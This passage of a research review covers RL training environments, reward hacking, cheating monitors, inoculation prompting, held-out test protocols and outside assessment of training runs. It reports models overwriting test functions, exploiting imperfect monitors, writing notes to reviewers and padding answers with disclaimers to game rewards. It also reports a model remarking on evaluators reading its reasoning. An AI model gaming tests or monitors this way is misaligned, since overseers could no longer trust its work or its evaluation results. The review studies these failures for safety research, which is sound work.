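Benchmarks written by other people are a harder test. Zeng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in all 400 of their environments, which raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times the computation. The model had already stopped improving on its old data, so any new material had an advantage. But the environments also beat a set of 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points when training started from a model without earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and logic, so these results are evidence of some general reasoning skill but don't show whether agents would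 handle unfamiliar tools better.

### Choosing environments under a fixed budget

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of visual environments, up to 200, while keeping total computation fixed. Performance did not rise steadily as environments were added, and sometimes fell.

The researchers then looked for a smaller, more varied set of environments. GPT-5 divided recorded attempts into small skills, such as identifying a target's position, and the researchers identified 72 core skills. Their program chose 30 environments, one at a time, favouring those that need new skills and avoiding those that resemble earlier choices or would push the model's weights in a conflicting direction.

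The table shows results in environments kept out of training. Single-turn scores are success rates in percent, and multi-turn scores are normalised rewards.

| Training environments | 4B model, single-turn | 4B model, multi-turn | 8B model, single-turn | 8B model, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
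| 30 chosen for varied skills | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The choice of environments mattered. With the same budget, each of 30 environments gets nearly seven times as much training as each of 200, but 30 random environments did no better overall than the full pool. The check for conflicts mattered most. Without it, the smaller model's average relative gain in unseen environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%.

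Images may explain part of the contrast with *RLVE*. In the visual environments, Zhu and colleagues found that training one model on the mixture, instead of a separate model on each environment, lowered average performance by 10.7%. When they converted the same environments to text, the drop was 1.3%.

Two smaller experiments suggest that variety also helps in text environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that spreading 20,000 programming problems over four environments instead of one improved results on mathematics tests. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that going from 50 to 75 tool-use environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. *EnvFactory* interprets this as diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlap with earlier ones, but the second step also added only 10 environments instead of 25.

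*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" can mean more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, or new worlds with different rules. Only new rules address the transfer gap directly, but more tasks under the same rules can still be very useful. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) adjust a problem generator during training to favour problems that the model can solve but often doesn't. A problem solved in one of eight attempts gets a priority of 7/8, one solved in seven gets 1/8, and one solved in none or all gets zero. On one task, DICE, their method reached 71.8, while the baselines levelled off at 33.3. The test used new difficulty settings of the same task, so it did not measure transfer to other tasks.

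The answer to Patel's question seems to be some of each. Coverage alone doesn't easily explain *RLVE*'s gains on outside benchmarks, but those gains are small. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on the 30 chosen environments changed scores on three general benchmarks by less than two points. Both results fall far short of the broad judgement Patel had in mind.

### Hidden tests and additional graders

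Adding environments also adds graders, each of which may have faults. Hiding the tests stops a model from copying the expected outputs into its code. But the model still learns something about what the tests accept from every reward, so with enough attempts it can find incorrect code that passes.

Using two graders helps if they make different mistakes. If each accepts 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. If both miss the same flaw, 10% still pass, and training will make answers with that flaw more common. Two language models trained on similar data may well miss the same flaws. Helff and colleagues' second check worked because renaming the trains tested something that the first check did not.

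A monitor that looks for cheating can provide a second check on the model's answers. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model overwrite the function running the tests. The model found the loophole in every training run, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the resulting models cheated on 79% of test problems. Penalising every cheating attempt reduced the cheating rate to about zero. Removing those attempts from training instead reduced it to 0.9%, perhaps because the model was still learning related habits, such as overwriting the function even when its solution was correct.

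That monitor was perfectly accurate because the researchers had planted the loophole. When they made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, penalised models cheated on an average of 15% of problems. Less accurate monitors also penalised honest work, which made the models worse at programming. A language-model judge detected cheating with 67% accuracy on recorded examples but only about 50% during training. Some models learned to exploit a monitor's flaws, so a monitor can itself become an imperfect proxy.

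### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, but it doesn't distinguish real solutions from shortcuts. Under the objective with the penalty, the best possible policy gives an output y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for any pass and 0 for a failure, training multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor. The table applies this to the earlier example of a hard task with 2% proper solutions and 8% shortcuts.

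| Policy | Proper solutions | Shortcuts | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Strong penalty, β = 0.5 | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| Weak penalty, β = 0.2 | 19% | 75% | 6% |

Each row has four shortcuts for every proper solution. A stronger KL penalty reduces shortcuts only by reducing everything the model learns, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Some developers, including Xiaomi, omit the penalty altogether, and *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* does the same.

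Early stopping needs a measure other than the training reward. In Helff and colleagues' run with a weak grader, for example, a developer who also tracked the stricter grader's score could have stopped when that score levelled off, with little loss. If the stricter grader is practical to run on every attempt, it makes more sense to train on it directly. Early stopping is more useful when that is impractical, as with human review. Reviewers could check 200 answers every 50 steps, but they could not grade the roughly 25,000 attempts in each of Xiaomi's updates.

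### Repairing faulty environments

Fixing the environment removes the reward for the shortcut. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes doing this in commercial training. In February 2026 the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

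By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, set a common specification and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

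The automated monitors still missed some faults, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that the repairs prevented worse incidents, but it did not train a matching production model without the repairs. The closest comparison is Hacker-Opus, which it trained on hackable environments instead of a normal mixture.

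Faults in environments matter more because their effects can be hard to detect afterwards. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers will always miss some faulty environments, so they also try to limit what a model learns from them. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. A model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to disregard instructions more generally, but a model that has permission is still following them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as tying the bad behaviour to a prompt that will be absent in deployment.

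Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation prompting with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned in other settings, such as one where they could frame a colleague. Models told that cheating counted as aligned behaviour also learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. Patching the loopholes also prevented the wider misconduct. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues with other models found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the result may depend on the model or the set-up.

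Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find vulnerabilities. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer who relied on the model's statements would have wrongly expected it to be less misaligned.

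Inoculation can also leave misconduct that returns under certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. Both are likely in commercial reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller there.

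Mixing harmful examples with good ones had a similar weakness. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions when insecure code made up 20% of its training examples, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English inoculation prompt with an invented token that users cannot type. They taught the model the token's meaning without changing its other weights, used the token as the prompt during training, and removed it before deployment. They compared this method with ordinary inoculation plus clean examples, and with GRAFT, which directs what the model learns from flagged examples into extra parameters and then deletes those parameters. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B after supervised training on examples of reward hacking.

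| Method | Misaligned answers when a user types the English prompt | Reward-hacking score without the prompt (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 30.4% | 78.4 |
| English prompt and clean examples | 14.7% | 16.9 |
| Invented token | 1.6% | 15.4 |
| GRAFT | 0.1% | 11.4 |

The English prompt already produced misaligned answers 12.0% of the time before this training, so ordinary inoculation added little risk. The difference between the two methods was much larger after training on reckless sports advice, when the prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time with ordinary inoculation and 0.1% with the token. The token method failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes also conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it, and on some models an attacker with access to the weights could restore much of it.

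According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Mythos Preview. A backup seems the right role for it, because in the experiment with the planted loophole it gave only modest and inconsistent protection against cheating itself. Users could still receive code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

### Private, refreshed and altered tests

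Some developers keep test questions private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, so that they stay out of training data. This also makes the questions hard for outsiders to check. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so they can become less secret with use. Developers can also still select whichever checkpoint scores highest, even if it does so by luck.

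Refreshed tests replace old questions with new ones. As with the altered tasks in MaxxBench, a fall in score is hard to interpret without a control, such as a model that finished training before either version appeared. Suppose the control falls from 60% to 52% and a newer model falls from 84% to 70%. Subtracting the control's 8-point drop from the newer model's original score gives an expected score of 76%, which is 6 points above its actual score. Subtracting the control's drop in log-odds (0.325) instead gives an expected score of 79%, which is 9 points above. Both estimates suggest some overfitting, but its size depends on how one assumes difficulty affects scores.

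Decontamination reports describe how a developer searched its training data for test questions and what it removed. A search for long runs of identical words finds copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. It also won't catch training tasks that imitate a benchmark without copying it, so finding no matches is no evidence that the developer didn't optimise for the benchmark. A report is more informative if it gives the search method and the model's score with the matching questions excluded.

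Developers can also limit how often they see test results, either with software such as the reusable holdout or by setting a rule. *RLiD* (2026), a paper on training language agents, acknowledges that its researchers logged test scores every 10 to 25 training iterations, which could have influenced their choices. They therefore reported the final checkpoint in their main results instead of the one with the best test score. This removes one reason the reported scores might be too high, but the researchers could still have changed the method after seeing the test scores. Hiding those scores until the end would have prevented that too.

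### A protocol for held-out environments

A developer could measure all three gaps more reliably with a procedure like this:

1. Group environments that share rules, tools or source material, and assign whole groups to training, development or a reserve. Splitting at random would put close relatives of the training environments in the reserve.
2. Reserve at least one grader and one interface as well, such as a panel of human reviewers and an agent program that nobody used during development.
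3. Write down the stopping rule before training starts. For example, stop when the average score in the development environments has not improved for 50 updates.
4. After making every other choice, test the starting model and the final model once under the reserved conditions.
5. Publish both models' scores under every condition, including the unflattering ones.

The results might look like this, with invented figures in percent.

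| Test conditions | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar environments, new tasks | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Familiar environments, reserved interface | 46 | 70 | 24 |
| Reserved environments, familiar type of grader | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Reserved environments, human reviewers | 34 | 40 | 6 |

After training, the model scores 28 points lower in held-out environments than in training environments. The gap was 10 points before training, so training widened it by 18. The score in held-out environments rose by 12 points, but human reviewers recognised only half of that gain.

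The number of held-out environments matters more than the number of tasks in each. If the true gain varies between environments with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 50 environments has a standard error of about 2 points. With four environments, the standard error is 7.5 points, even with thousands of tasks in each.

Results from reserved environments become less reliable once they guide development. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good training recipes and keeps the one with the highest score in the 50 reserved environments. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. The developer may also study the failures and build training environments that resemble them, so that training imitates the reserved tests too. Anthropic's new simulations of the PyPI incident are useful safety checks, but if they shape training, developers can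 no longer use them to measure how Claude handles situations nobody anticipated.

One solution is to test each release on part of the reserve and then move that part to development. A reserve of 60 environments would last four releases at 15 each, but the standard error would rise from about 2 points to about 4. Developers therefore have to keep building new environments or accept less precise results.

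### Outside assessment of training runs

Outsiders who see only the finished model cannot tell whether a developer followed such a protocol. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that independent assessors examine how developers produced a model, mainly to detect scheming. Tests of finished models have become harder to interpret for that purpose. When Apollo Research tested Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it misbehaved much less than its predecessors but mentioned being tested much more. In one case its reasoning included "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

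Apollo Research describes three kinds of assessment. In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test saved versions of the model from different points in training, which may reveal a tendency that later training hides. Data inspections cover the examples, environments, graders and recorded attempts. Process reviews examine what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

Process reviews are especially relevant to overfitting. After a bad result, a developer may add data, repair an environment or return to an earlier checkpoint. Each change can be reasonable, but repeating this cycle many times optimises the model for whatever measures the developer is watching. A log of these decisions could show how often test results guided training and whether the developer kept to its stopping rule.

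The main obstacle to assessing training runs is secrecy, because training methods are among a company's most valuable information. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two nearby checkpoints that behave differently. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if companies adopted them.

There are partial precedents for outside review of a whole training run. OpenAI has had outside experts review its methods and evidence when it was impractical for them to run their own tests, and it addressed the gaps they found. For the investigation of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers only those incidents.

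Even with full access, assessors would lack a standard for judging what they found. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much repeated correction is acceptable, and expects agreement only after developers start disclosing how much of it they do.
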